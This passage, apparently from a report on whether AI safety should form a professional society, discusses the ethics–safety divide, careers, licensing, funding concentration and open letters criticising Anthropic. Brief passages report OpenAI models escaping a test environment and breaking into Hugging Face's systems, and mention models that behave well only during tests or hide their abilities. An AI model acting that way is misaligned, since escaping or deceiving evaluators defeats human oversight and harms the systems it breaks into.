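| Disengagement | Little or no discussion of the other field | 95.4% of the total |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Takes up both fields' concerns without examining their disagreements | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Works on a shared problem and faces the disagreements | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Rejects the other field's way of seeing the problem | 32 |

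75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never referred to the other field. On this measure, ethicists ignore safety researchers more than safety researchers ignore them, although ethicists often make the opposite accusation. However, a reference can be very slight. Ethics papers were also over four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, though only 1.48% of them were.

The 95.4% figure is less serious than it sounds, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scoring can't distinguish refusal from having no reason to raise the subject. Most papers are about a narrow problem, and someone who proves a theorem about how a robot explores a warehouse isn't refusing to engage with ethicists by not mentioning them. The scoring is also uncertain. When the researchers checked 272 papers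 themselves, their agreement with the model was at first only moderate on engagement and lower on integration. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

Among the 59 bridging papers, the few that do engage, about 30% dealt with moral reasoning and 25% with reward models, which learn what people want from an AI system. Each topic accounted for about 10% of the disengaged papers. A bridging paper might, for example, use a safety technique to examine whose values a chatbot should follow. None of the bridging papers dealt with making models robust against attack, which was the subject of about a fifth of the disengaged papers.

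Separation between disciplines on technical subjects can do harm. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language have made models' predictions more biased against marginalised groups. An engineer who measures only toxicity would call such a method a success. An ethics researcher would probably have checked for bias, but may not know the method exists.

### One roof, separate rooms

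The established associations already host a good deal of work from both fields. AAAI runs an alignment track at its main conference and also has AIES, but the two meetings are held months apart in different cities. FAccT has been an ACM conference since its second year. Even so, three-quarters of the papers at the ethics conferences don't address safety at all.

IASEAI brings the fields together at one venue. Roytburg and Miller, whose paper appeared in its proceedings, welcome this but note that its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They want joint tracks, mixed review panels, and doctoral workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together. Otherwise, IASEAI could produce what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalised coexistence, in which people share a venue but talk past one another.

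Bo and colleagues interviewed 17 researchers, most of them probably recruited through IASEAI. Interviewees liked having a meeting for several disciplines, but felt that IASEAI's conference still reflected safety more than ethics. One governance researcher said this was because "the safety groups have money and presence", and a sociotechnical researcher said that attempts at bridging "didn't quite work this year". These quotes are only two people's impressions of a young conference. In the wider survey of 93 researchers, technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less than sociotechnical or governance researchers did. Most of the sample came through a conference that advertises its mixture of disciplines, so technical researchers elsewhere may well collaborate across disciplines even less.

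IASEAI could copy the Harvard experiment to test whether better-organised meetings would help. Suppose 400 safety researchers and 400 ethics researchers attend its next conference, and the organisers randomly assign each to a session with 20 people from the other field. That would create 8,000 cross-field pairs. If the effect were as large as at Harvard, about ten more of those pairs would apply for a grant together than if they had not shared a session. The number would probably be lower, because the Harvard researchers had a particular grant to apply for and worked near one another. But the sessions would cost little, and comparing pairs who shared a session with pairs who didn't would show whether the sessions led to partnerships that would not have formed anyway.

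## Effects on field identity and careers

Someone who works between AI safety and law, or between safety and psychology, will eventually have to tell a hiring committee what kind of researcher they are. A professional society can help by giving the field a name that outsiders may recognise and a list of people who accept that name. Its prizes give newcomers examples of work to imitate, and its yearly meeting helps them find out who their colleagues are. Its officers and editors also have to decide who doesn't belong, even if they only do this by rejecting papers.

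### Membership as a badge

Some people join a society partly to feel that they belong to its field. In *Taking the Pulse of Scientific Societies*, Gallagher recalls joining the British Society for Immunology as a doctoral student because he was eager to consider himself an immunologist. He calls himself atypical, since legitimacy is not among members' top reasons for joining. Surveys may understate this motive, though, because few people would admit to it.

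The statistician Nicole Lazar joined the American Statistical Association at the start of graduate school, and the Institute of Mathematical Statistics a few years later, after coming to identify as a mathematical statistician. A university department had presumably shaped most of that identity by then. AI safety has hardly any departments of its own, so a society would have to do more to shape its members' professional identity.

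Anyone can join IASEAI, so membership shows that a person cares about the subject but is weak evidence of competence. AAAI membership is also open, but a hiring committee would recognise the title of AAAI Fellow.

### Drawing the line

Sociologists call drawing lines between a field and its rivals "boundary-work". Gieryn (1983) introduced the term in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* to describe how scientists gain authority, jobs or money by presenting science to the public in ways that compare well with other activities. The description can change with the rival. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall called science practical and empirical when he compared it with religion, but theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when he compared it with engineering. Gieryn doesn't accuse him of dishonesty, because science is all of these things.

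Gieryn's other main historical case is about who may have a place in scientific institutions. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, phrenologists claimed to judge character from bumps on the skull. Anatomists and their allies replied that phrenologists had religious and political aims, that their theories were too vague to test, and that they appealed to popular opinion rather than to experts. George Combe, the leading phrenologist, answered that the experts had made up their minds in advance, and told his audiences to observe nature for themselves.

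Combe and his brother founded a phrenological society in 1820, but it could not make up for his rejection by established institutions. Edinburgh University refused him its chair of logic, the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely discussed phrenology, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a section.

The anatomists were right about phrenology, and a field that can't exclude bad work has little to offer its members. But they also had an interest in protecting the usual division of labour, in which they studied the body and philosophers studied the mind. Phrenologists challenged it by claiming to have the only complete science of man. An established association could reject a sounder field for similar reasons.

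AI safety already has boundaries of the kind Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn about, such as the Alignment Journal's rule against most benchmark papers. Like Tyndall, safety researchers can also describe their work differently to different audiences, presenting it to machine-learning engineers as ordinary good engineering and to donors as protection against catastrophe. Both descriptions may be sincere, but a society would have to choose which to put first on its website.

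### A field with 35 definitions

Synthetic biology, which applies engineering methods to the design of living things, acquired a strong identity without much agreement on its definition. In 2014 the European Commission's scientific advisers counted 35 published definitions. Sociologists collecting the field's papers from 2000 to 2012 added eleven other terms to their search because they expected some authors not to use the name "synthetic biology".

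Much of synthetic biologists' shared identity seems to come from a student competition. *Community and Identity in Contemporary Technosciences* (Kastenhofer and Molyneux-Hodgson, 2021) describes the International Genetically Engineered Machine competition (iGEM), which MIT launched in 2003. Teams of students from several disciplines design, build and test a biological system made of interchangeable parts, then present it at an annual "Jamboree". About 6,000 people take part each year, and since 2017 the organisers have run a network for former participants. A biologist and an engineer who have spent months on the same project probably both know what synthetic biologists do, even if neither could define the field.

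iGEM describes itself as "instrumental in the building of the discipline", and Kastenhofer and Molyneux-Hodgson leave open how to interpret that claim. Synthetic biology was also attracting a lot of money and attention at the time, so nobody can say how it would have fared without the competition.

AI safety's fellowships and training programmes probably have a similar effect on the people who get in. Some people complain that the field recruits through friends. An open competition could help by reaching students whom nobody in the field knows, but it would not create permanent jobs for them.

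### Careers between disciplines

University departments do most academic hiring. *Antecedents and near-term consequences for interdisciplinary dissertators* quotes the sociologist Andrew Abbott's argument that disciplines will endlessly recreate themselves as long as their own members choose the new staff. *Anthroengineering*, an article in favour of combining anthropology with engineering, describes how this hurts people who work across the two fields. Departments often regard them as neither "real" anthropologists nor "real" engineers, and the more interdisciplinary they are, the harder it is for them to get a permanent post. Advocates of the new field have an obvious interest in making this claim, but larger studies partly support it.

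In *Prominent but Less Productive* (2015), Leahey, Beckman and Stanko studied almost 900 scientists at American research centres and their 32,000 articles. They scored scientists as more interdisciplinary if their references came from more disciplines and from disciplines that were further apart. A scientist at the 80th percentile published 24 articles, compared with 26 for one at the 20th. Assuming equal output, the more interdisciplinary scientist received 297 citations rather than 253, but once the researchers accounted for the lower output, the total effect on citations was slightly negative.

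Leahey and colleagues conclude that most of the delay behind the lower output comes before peer review, while people learn an unfamiliar subject and try to understand their collaborators. Unfriendly reviewers don't seem to be the main cause. Among 711 articles in two journals, the more interdisciplinary ones spent no longer under review. That sample left out rejected papers, but in a set of working papers the team followed, those eventually published were, if anything, more interdisciplinary than the rest. Scientists who kept working with the same people lost less output, and those in fields where crossing disciplines was normal lost almost none.

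A new society might do more by first helping collaborators from different fields, such as a lawyer and a computer scientist, stay in touch for their second and third papers. Founders often want a journal with sympathetic reviewers, but that would address the smaller problem.

Interdisciplinary researchers tend to stop publishing sooner. *Slow convergence* (Berkes, Marion and colleagues, 2024) followed 154,021 people who earned biomedical doctorates between 1970 and 2013. Half of the most interdisciplinary 1% stopped publishing within about eight years, while it took more than 20 years for half of the moderately interdisciplinary researchers to stop. The study counts a publishing career as over after five years without a publication, so some of those who stopped may have gone to good jobs in companies.

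The researchers who began as the most interdisciplinary became less so over time, while those who began in one discipline broadened their work. The safer plan for an individual may therefore be to build a reputation in an established discipline and branch out later. If everyone in a new field did this, few of them would have trained in it from the start of their careers.

The best evidence on hiring comes from *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines*, by Zheng, Peng and colleagues (2025). They examined 32,977 people who earned doctorates between 2005 and 2018 and then found tenure-track jobs (which can lead to a permanent post) at 355 American universities. They scored doctoral research from 0 to 1, with higher scores for research that drew on more fields and on fields further apart.

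For example, if the distance between computer science and law on the index were 0.8, research that draws three-quarters on computer science and one-quarter on law would score 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.3. An even split would score 0.4.

In four of the five broad areas that Zheng and colleagues studied, an extra 0.1 on this index lowered the odds of a job at a top-5% university by 10.5% to 13.1%. For a candidate with a 10% chance, that would be a fairly small drop, to about 9%. But everyone in the sample had found a tenure-track job somewhere, so the study can't show how many interdisciplinary candidates found none.

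Mathematics and computing, the fifth area, was largely an exception, so most alignment researchers may be less affected. But the disadvantage did appear there among people with doctorates from the highest-ranked universities. In every area it fell mainly on people who applied for jobs in the field of their doctorate. A philosopher who wrote half a thesis on neural networks may therefore be at a disadvantage when applying for jobs in philosophy but not in computer science.

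However, *Navigating interdisciplinary coastal research in the UK* cites a study by Millar in which people with interdisciplinary dissertations did better at finding academic positions and published more. The article suggests this may be because interdisciplinary projects offer plenty of fixed-term jobs, while disciplinary boundaries matter most for permanent ones.

### Jobs in AI safety

Most full-time AI safety researchers work at AI companies or non-profits and don't depend on university departments. These companies and non-profits know the field well enough to judge a candidate's work themselves, so they have little need for a society to vouch for anyone.

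Universities advertise jobs that include AI safety, but the name seems to appear more often in the titles of temporary posts than permanent ones. In February 2026, UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist* (2026) offered a one-year job in AI safety at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, paying $124,200 to $156,000. Carnegie Mellon advertised for a postdoctoral researcher on AI safety in late 2025. By contrast, UC Irvine's *Assistant Professor (Tenure-Track) Position in AI/ML* is for a job in AI generally, and lists "security, privacy and safety" among the possible specialisms. University of Georgia's *Hiring Tenure Track Assistant Professor Positions* includes a post emphasising AI security. These few adverts can't establish a general pattern, and nobody seems to have counted them all.

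The name "AI safety" can also cover unexpected topics. Binghamton University's *Tenure-Track Assistant/Associate Professor AI and Society*, for a job starting in September 2026, lists adversarial AI, platform integrity, bot detection, and robust and secure systems under the heading "AI Safety & Trustworthiness". Someone who studies whether a model might deceive its makers could apply, but would have to explain the connection. A society with a well-known definition of AI safety might make such headings more consistent, although universities would be free to ignore the definition.

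King's College London and Imperial College opened a publicly funded doctoral centre in safe and trusted AI in 2019, and the University of York later opened one in safe AI systems. Elsewhere, a student who wants to write a thesis on alignment normally applies to a computer science department and competes for jobs with its other graduates.

Irvine's list may show an advantage of AI safety not having a separate identity. The department counts safety among the fundamentals of AI, so anyone it hires in AI might work on safety. If AI safety became a separate discipline, the department might leave it to specialists and then not hire any. But that need not happen, since toxicologists adopted the geneticists' mutation tests even though the geneticists had their own society.

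### A conference paper or a forum post

A hiring committee member who knows nothing about alignment can still recognise NeurIPS on a CV. The name shows that reviewers with no particular loyalty to the candidate accepted the paper in competition with many others. A high score on the Alignment Forum shows that people already in the field liked a post. That may be a better sign of the post's value, but it is harder for outsiders to interpret.

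David Krueger's 2023 LessWrong post led to a long argument about whether safety researchers should work to win this kind of legitimacy. Krueger proposed that funders insist on work that outsiders can read. One commenter objected that thousands of researchers already have to publish formally to keep their funding, and that adding another dozen would help only if their papers were worth more than what they would otherwise have done.

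Other defenders of forums thought formal publication was worse than forum posting. Someone who had recently moved from neuroscience complained that referees discuss a paper in private, while forum comments are public. Another contributor claimed to have reached far more neuroscientists through posts and direct contact than journal papers would have. This person sometimes wrote to a peer-reviewed paper's author and learned that hardly anyone else had read the paper closely.

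A critic replied that this contributor was unusually proactive and had a doctorate, and that a young researcher without one would struggle to be taken seriously based on forum posts. The critic also argued that authors were wrong to weigh their own time against their own benefit, because most of the benefit of publishing goes to other people.

Another participant showed forum articles to people in machine learning. Some had never heard of the author and assumed that journals had good reasons for rejecting the work. Others couldn't judge an argument with so little connection to code or mathematics. A reader from mainstream machine learning found LessWrong research harder to follow than academic papers, despite disliking much about the academic style.

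These are anecdotes, and people who comment on LessWrong are not a random sample of researchers. The defenders have a good case for established researchers, but the critics have the better case for anyone who may one day want a university job. A preprint is a reasonable compromise, as several people in the discussion said, but it still takes some extra work, because moderators of the main preprint server have rejected some hastily converted forum posts.

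A commenter on Krueger's post later said that the field had moved significantly towards formal publication over the previous two years. AAAI's alignment track has since made formal publication easier.

### A home for people who fit no department

Some researchers care less about credentials than about finding colleagues who take their questions seriously. In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) describe feeling like outsiders in computing. All three are graduate students in the United States who trained in computer science and study the harm AI does. In one undergraduate assignment, they had to delete unusual medical records before training a model to predict insurance risk, and they recognised people like themselves among the deleted cases. They had trouble finding mentors in computing and turned to law, disability justice, education and health policy. Later they found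 an academic community where they felt able to speak freely.

These three personal accounts come from the critical side of AI research, and a safety researcher might feel out of place for different reasons. The accounts do show why some people want a community of their own. But the three presented their paper at AIES, a conference under an established association, so a separate society isn't the only way to provide such a community.

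A 2010 column in The Scientist argued that scientific societies generally serve the status quo rather than the emerging parts of a field, and that they serve young scientists worst of all. If that is right, AAAI and ACM are poor places for a new specialty, and an AI safety society would eventually serve later specialties poorly too.

### Belonging to several societies

Researchers can belong to more than one society. In the poll of The Scientist's readers, Grimwade found that 82.4% belonged to at least one society and 21.4% to four or more. The poll is old and its sample was small, but Wiley also found more people belonging to several societies at once in its surveys in the years before 2019.

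Lazar recommends joining the societies of other disciplines as well as one's own. Many statisticians work with neuroscientists, astronomers or economists, and their methods are more likely to be used if they present them at meetings in those fields. A safety researcher could likewise join IASEAI to meet other safety researchers and AAAI to reach AI researchers who might use their work.

The people who most need an established identity are the least likely to manage membership in two societies. Lazar put the dues of many societies at $100 to $300 a year, usually without conference registration, which is a lot for a student to pay twice. Many younger researchers haven't joined any society. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Generation Gap* (2015), 21% of Millennials who had not joined said the main reason was that nobody had invited them. Another 37% said they had no reason to join, had never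 thought of it, or didn't know what their field offered.

Researchers who join two societies generally can't publish the same paper with both, because conferences with formal proceedings tend to reject work that has already appeared in another's. A paper in IASEAI's proceedings, for example, can't normally go to NeurIPS as well. Researchers can instead write different papers for different audiences. Leahey and colleagues found that scientists who published in several disciplines, but kept each paper within one of them, were more productive than others. A safety researcher could send a paper on an experiment to NeurIPS and one on the experiment's legal consequences to IASEAI. A doctoral student with time for only one paper would have to choose, and one hoping for a job in computer science would probably choose NeurIPS.

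## Rules of conduct, independence and public voice

Members of a professional society agree to follow its rules, and when its officers make a public statement, outsiders may assume that the members support it. AI safety researchers would find both difficult, because many of them work for the companies most likely to object to a strict rule or a critical statement, and many others depend on a few donors.

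### From a code to a licence

A professional body can publish a code of conduct, expel members who break it or, if the law allows, decide who may work in the occupation.

| Power | What it requires | What an offender loses |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a code | Agreement on a text | Perhaps the respect of colleagues |
| Expelling members | A clear rule, fair hearings, evidence, and a membership worth keeping | Membership |
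| Controlling entry to the occupation | A law that makes a licence compulsory, recognised training or exams, and a board that can investigate | The right to do the work |

An AI safety society could probably write a code within a few months, but expelling people for breaking it would be much harder. Suppose someone complains that a member hid bad test results for a company's unreleased model. The company owns the evidence and has no duty to hand it over, and the member may have signed a contract that forbids discussing it. An expelled member would also lose little apart from some reputation, since anyone can join IASEAI and no employer is known to require membership.

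### What doctors can enforce

American doctors had a code of conduct long before they had effective licensing. The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted its code at its founding meeting in 1847, when most states did little to control who practised medicine. In the early 1880s West Virginia's medical society helped persuade the legislature to require doctors to hold a diploma from a reputable college, have ten years' practice in the state or pass an exam. The state's board of health rejected Frank Dent's diploma, which came from a college of "eclectic" medicine, a rival tradition that favoured herbal remedies. A court fined him for practising anyway, and in 1889 the US Supreme Court upheld the law. Controlling who could practise therefore took a legislature, a board with the authority to judge colleges, and doctors willing to exclude their rivals.

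Russell has suggested a weapons rule for IASEAI's members, modeled on the AMA's rule against taking part in executions. Stellar Moments presents the weapons rule only as a possibility, and it is unclear whether IASEAI's council has gone further.

The AMA first took this position in 1980, and its code defines what counts as taking part. A doctor may not prescribe or inject the drugs, monitor the prisoner's vital signs, or attend as a physician, but may certify the death once someone else has declared it. A rule on weapons would need similar detail. Writing the targeting software for an autonomous drone would presumably break it. It is less clear whether the rule should bar a researcher from testing that software to make the drone less likely to hit civilians, or from publishing a general method for recognising objects in video.

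The AMA's rule has not kept doctors out of execution chambers. Most American doctors don't belong to the AMA, and those who do risk only their membership. Even a licensing body can't enforce an ethical rule that conflicts with the law. In 2007 North Carolina's medical licensing board announced that it might discipline doctors who took an active part in executions. But state law required a doctor to be present, and in 2009 the state's supreme court ruled that the board had exceeded its authority.

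The American Board of Anesthesiology, though a private body, may have had more influence. In 2010 it decided that anaesthesiologists who took part in lethal injections could lose their certification, which many hospitals expect their staff to hold. A society can therefore have power without legal backing if employers require its credential. AI companies don't require any credential in AI safety, and a company with defence contracts would have little reason to choose one that rules out weapons work.

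### Why ACM opposed licensing

In 1998 Texas became the first American state to license software engineers. ACM and the IEEE Computer Society had been working together for several years to make software engineering a profession, and both adopted a joint code of ethics for it, but they disagreed about licensing. ACM's council came out against it in 1999, and the following year ACM left the two societies' joint committee, which it thought had become too closely identified with licensing.

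ACM's main objection to licensing was that nobody knew enough about how to make software reliable. The public would take a licence to mean that its holder could produce safe software, which no exam could establish. The standard engineering exams also covered subjects such as chemistry and thermodynamics, which few programmers use.

Supporters of licensing carried on without ACM, and a national exam in software engineering began in 2013. Only 81 people took it in its first five sittings, and the exam council dropped it after 2019. Most states let engineers work on their employer's own products without a licence, so hardly anyone at a software company needed to pass. The exam's failure shows how little a licence matters if people can do the same job without one, though it doesn't prove that ACM was right about the state of knowledge.

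ACM's objection applies more strongly to AI safety. Software engineers in 2000 knew what a program was supposed to do and could read its code. Researchers who test a large language model are much less able to establish why it behaved well.

### The case for licensing AI engineers

In *Setting a Higher Bar*, Sharma (2023) argues for the strong form of control anyway. Under this plan, a federal or state law would require AI engineers to hold a licence. A body of AI engineers would set the entry requirements, write a code of conduct and decide which work needs a licence. Tribunals could fine engineers or suspend their licences, and people harmed by an AI system could sue the engineers for malpractice.

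Sharma's best argument is that a licence would protect engineers from their managers. Today, if an engineer refuses to skip a safety check to meet a launch date, the manager can give the job to someone else. If every qualified replacement would also risk their licence, the launch has to wait. This works only if the licence is compulsory, so a voluntary society can't offer the same protection.

Sharma's reply to people who say that AI has no settled standards is that other professions began with crude rules against the worst practices and improved them over time. Such a rule might require engineers to check training data for private information, or to have people attack a model before its release to find its weaknesses. These rules would help with familiar harms but would do less about a model that behaves well only during tests, because there is no agreed way to detect that.

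The malpractice standard has the same weakness. Courts would compare an engineer's decisions with the profession's customary practice, as they do with doctors. If every company relied on the same inadequate test, an engineer who used it would have a good defence.

Sharma also assumed in 2023 that people would keep building the models. In September 2026 Anthropic's model Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. A licensed engineer could still approve the work, as a senior civil engineer stamps juniors' drawings, but there might be far more code than anyone could read.

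### A code for research claims

A code can also apply to papers instead of people. Navaie proposes eight principles for alignment research, including independent verification of results and a structured account of what remains uncertain. Journals, funders and laboratories would score papers against them. The code is meant to let outsiders check how researchers reached a claim about safety, and would not certify any AI system as safe. It sets out four levels of disclosure, because publishing every detail of an attack on a model could help criminals, and companies want to protect trade secrets.

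In a trial on eight alignment papers, agreement between the raters was 0.79, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is encouraging for a new scoring system, though eight papers are very few. The papers scored close to zero on the principle about uncertainty, which requires more than an ordinary discussion of limitations. In Navaie's separate pilot study, only four of the ten papers reported how a method performed in the worst case or under attack.

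If only one laboratory adopted this code, it would do extra work and publish later than its rivals. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem. A society with a journal could address it by asking every author to follow the code, but so could the Alignment Journal, which has no members. A large funder could go further by making compliance a condition of its grants.

### Who employs the researchers and who funds them

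If Glass.ai's count from early 2026 is right, about 27% of full-time AI safety researchers work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or xAI. About 135 people worked for government bodies in September 2025. That leaves nearly 900, mostly at non-profits and universities. In a society with the same proportions, company staff could not win an election by themselves, but if they voted together they could block any by-law change that needed a three-quarters majority.

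The money is more concentrated than the jobs. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main philanthropic funders of AI safety, though Manifund describes the figures as often best guesses. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $409 million in 2025, or 72% of the total for funders with a figure for that year. Manifund expects it to give $1 billion in 2026, or 54% of a much larger total of about $1.85 billion. Both percentages are rough because funders give to one another, so some money appears twice in the list. Coefficient's $1 billion is also for catastrophic risks in general, not only those from AI.

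The growing number of funds also makes the donors look more varied than they are. Coefficient's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round for 2026, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supplied the rest. Both men also support a new fund, Lightcone Commons. The second-largest funder on Manifund's list for 2026 is the OpenAI Foundation, at $250 million. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a researcher who leaves OpenAI for a non-profit could still depend on the company's success.

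Some organisations depend more on a single funder than others. Epoch AI's *Funders* records a single grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, for general support. FAR.AI has a wider range of backers. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists several, including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body.

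Donors can discipline researchers more easily than a society could. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its recommendation of a grant to one researcher over public statements that it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The fund may have been right, and private donors can choose whom they support. But it did not need a published code or a vote by the researcher's colleagues, and losing a grant usually hurts a researcher more than being expelled from a society would.

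Some funders try to limit AI companies' influence. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from the major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient sometimes invests in AI businesses, and by default it gives the shares to a malaria charity so that its policy grants don't depend on how those businesses perform. Neither measure makes researchers less dependent on the donors.

### Speaking through open letters

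AI safety researchers have no society to speak for them, so they mostly make public statements through open letters. *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They say that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but "races to build it first", and that it uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public.

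Mint gives the details behind these charges. In February 2026 Anthropic removed a commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures were inadequate. Its filing for the share sale described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York.

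Only a minority of the 92 people on the list at launch do research on AI safety. The 92 include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, at least ten mathematicians, several novelists, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster progress. By 24 November the list had grown to more than 1,000 people, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

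Some signatories have held office in the bodies that might speak for the field. Thomas Dietterich signed as a former president of AAAI. Mark Nitzberg, IASEAI's interim executive director, signed under his title at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Neither signature commits AAAI or IASEAI to anything. This lets officeholders speak freely, but it also means nobody knows how many members of either body agree with them.

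It isn't entirely clear who wrote the statement. The Center for AI Safety's press release *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says the centre "joined" a coalition, but the centre's newsletter says it led the effort. Most people asked to sign an open letter can only accept the text or decline.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment for *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and it is unclear whether it has responded since. It had replied to similar criticism before. In September, after a researcher resigned and accused it of "gambling with our lives", a spokesperson said that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. In October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered another critic by listing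 costly decisions, including strict filters on biological questions and a delay to its Mythos model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that their cost was substantial.

Other people attacked the signatories. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a newsletter article hostile to AI regulation, accuses groups such as the Center for AI Safety of wanting power for themselves, because they favour government controls on computing and research. That accusation doesn't answer the charges against Anthropic, but an AI safety society that criticised a company could expect similar attacks on its motives.

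### Which letters company staff will sign

Three recent letters differ enormously in how many people at the leading companies signed them.

| Letter | Main message | Signatories employed by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Ban the development of superintelligence until it is safe and the public supports it | 15 |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Prepare tools that could slow automated AI research if necessary | 1,095 |
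| MisAnthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic is not a safe AI company | None listed at launch |

The figure of 15 comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), which found that no one in the three companies' leadership had signed. The July figure, from Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, amounts to 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google's AI operations. Amodei signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

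One explanation is that employees will sign what their employers can accept, as the July letter criticised no company and asked only for preparations. It was also written for employees, while the other two were for anyone. Its timing helped too, because OpenAI had revealed earlier that month that some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, as Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes.

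There are other signs that employees feel some pressure. By 28 July, 1,134 people had signed the July letter, 267 of them (24%) anonymously. Mowshowitz writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that companies discourage current staff from talking publicly about the risk of extinction, mostly through workplace culture but sometimes by withholding permission. This is one commentator's account, but it would help explain why people who give interviews on the subject have usually left their jobs.

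A secret ballot would protect employees better than a public list of names, and it would also show how many people disagree. If IASEAI asked 2,000 members whether Anthropic was a safe company, and 1,100 said no and 900 said yes, everyone would learn that 45% considered it safe. An open letter with 1,100 names doesn't show how many people read it and refused to sign.

Ballots might be even more useful for judging whether scientists agree that superintelligence would be safe. The signatories of the October 2025 letter wanted a ban to last until there was "broad scientific consensus" on this, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. They named no body that could decide when scientists had reached that consensus. A society could poll its members, although the result would depend heavily on whom it had admitted.

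Open letters can be published faster than a society's statements. The MisAnthropic organisers could publish on the eve of the share sale, when investors and journalists were paying attention. A society would normally have to write a draft, collect members' comments and hold a council vote, and might have finished months after the sale. But open letters have not had much success so far. The Decoder concludes that the 2023 pause letter had no effect on the pace of the industry.

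### Does taking a position cost credibility?

Scientists who oppose campaigning by their societies worry that the public will stop trusting them on the science. The American Physical Society offers some evidence. In 2007 its council adopted a statement that called the evidence for global warming "incontrovertible". Well under 1% of members petitioned for a different text, and the council turned them down. The Nobel laureate Ivar Giaever resigned over the wording in 2011. The society later reviewed the statement and asked its members for comments. In November 2015, after nearly two years, it adopted a version without that word.

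The physicists' society kept nearly all its members, so the dispute did it little internal harm. It might have avoided much of the trouble by consulting them before the first vote. But the dispute was about a finding that most experts accepted. An AI safety society that supported a ban on superintelligence would take sides on a question that divides its own field, and could lose many more members.

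Experiments give mixed evidence on whether advocacy by scientists reduces the wider public's trust. In a 2017 study, John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans posts by a fictional climate scientist. Those who read a call for action on climate change generally trusted the scientist as much as those who read only facts, except that a call to build more nuclear power stations reduced trust. Floyd Zhang studied the effect of the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for president in 2020. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less and were less willing to read its articles on COVID-19, while Biden supporters' trust hardly rose. The damage seems to depend on how partisan the position looks. A society would probably risk less trust by supporting safety tests than by urging the public to reject a particular company.

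The usual argument against a society staying silent is that silence also helps whoever benefits from leaving things as they are. A lenient position on interrogation harmed the American Psychological Association. In 2005 a task force, most of whose voting members had ties to the military or intelligence agencies, concluded that psychologists could ethically help with national-security interrogations. In 2008 members forced a referendum, and 59% voted to keep psychologists out of sites such as Guantánamo Bay that violated international law. Outside investigators reported in 2015 that association officials had coordinated with the Defense Department, a large employer of psychologists, to keep the ethics rules loose. The association apologised, and its council voted almost unanimously to ban psychologists from taking part in such interrogations. Some of the people the report criticised dispute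 its findings and have sued.

AI safety has a similar problem, because a society's rules would also cover the companies that employ many of its researchers. The referendum suggests that ordinary members with a vote can correct leaders who are too close to an employer, though doing so took three years. The association's code of ethics had little power over the two psychologists who designed the CIA's harsh interrogation programme, since one had resigned in 2006 and the other had never joined.

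A society can also give technical advice without joining a campaign. In 1987 the American Physical Society published a study of lasers and particle beams as defences against nuclear missiles, while the Reagan administration was spending heavily on the idea. The panel included researchers from industry and government laboratories and had access to classified research. It found that at least another decade of research was needed to know whether such weapons were feasible. An AI safety society could set up a similar panel to judge whether present tests would catch a model hiding its abilities. The panel would need AI companies to let their researchers take part and share unpublished results, but the society, unlike a licensing board, could not compel them to do so.
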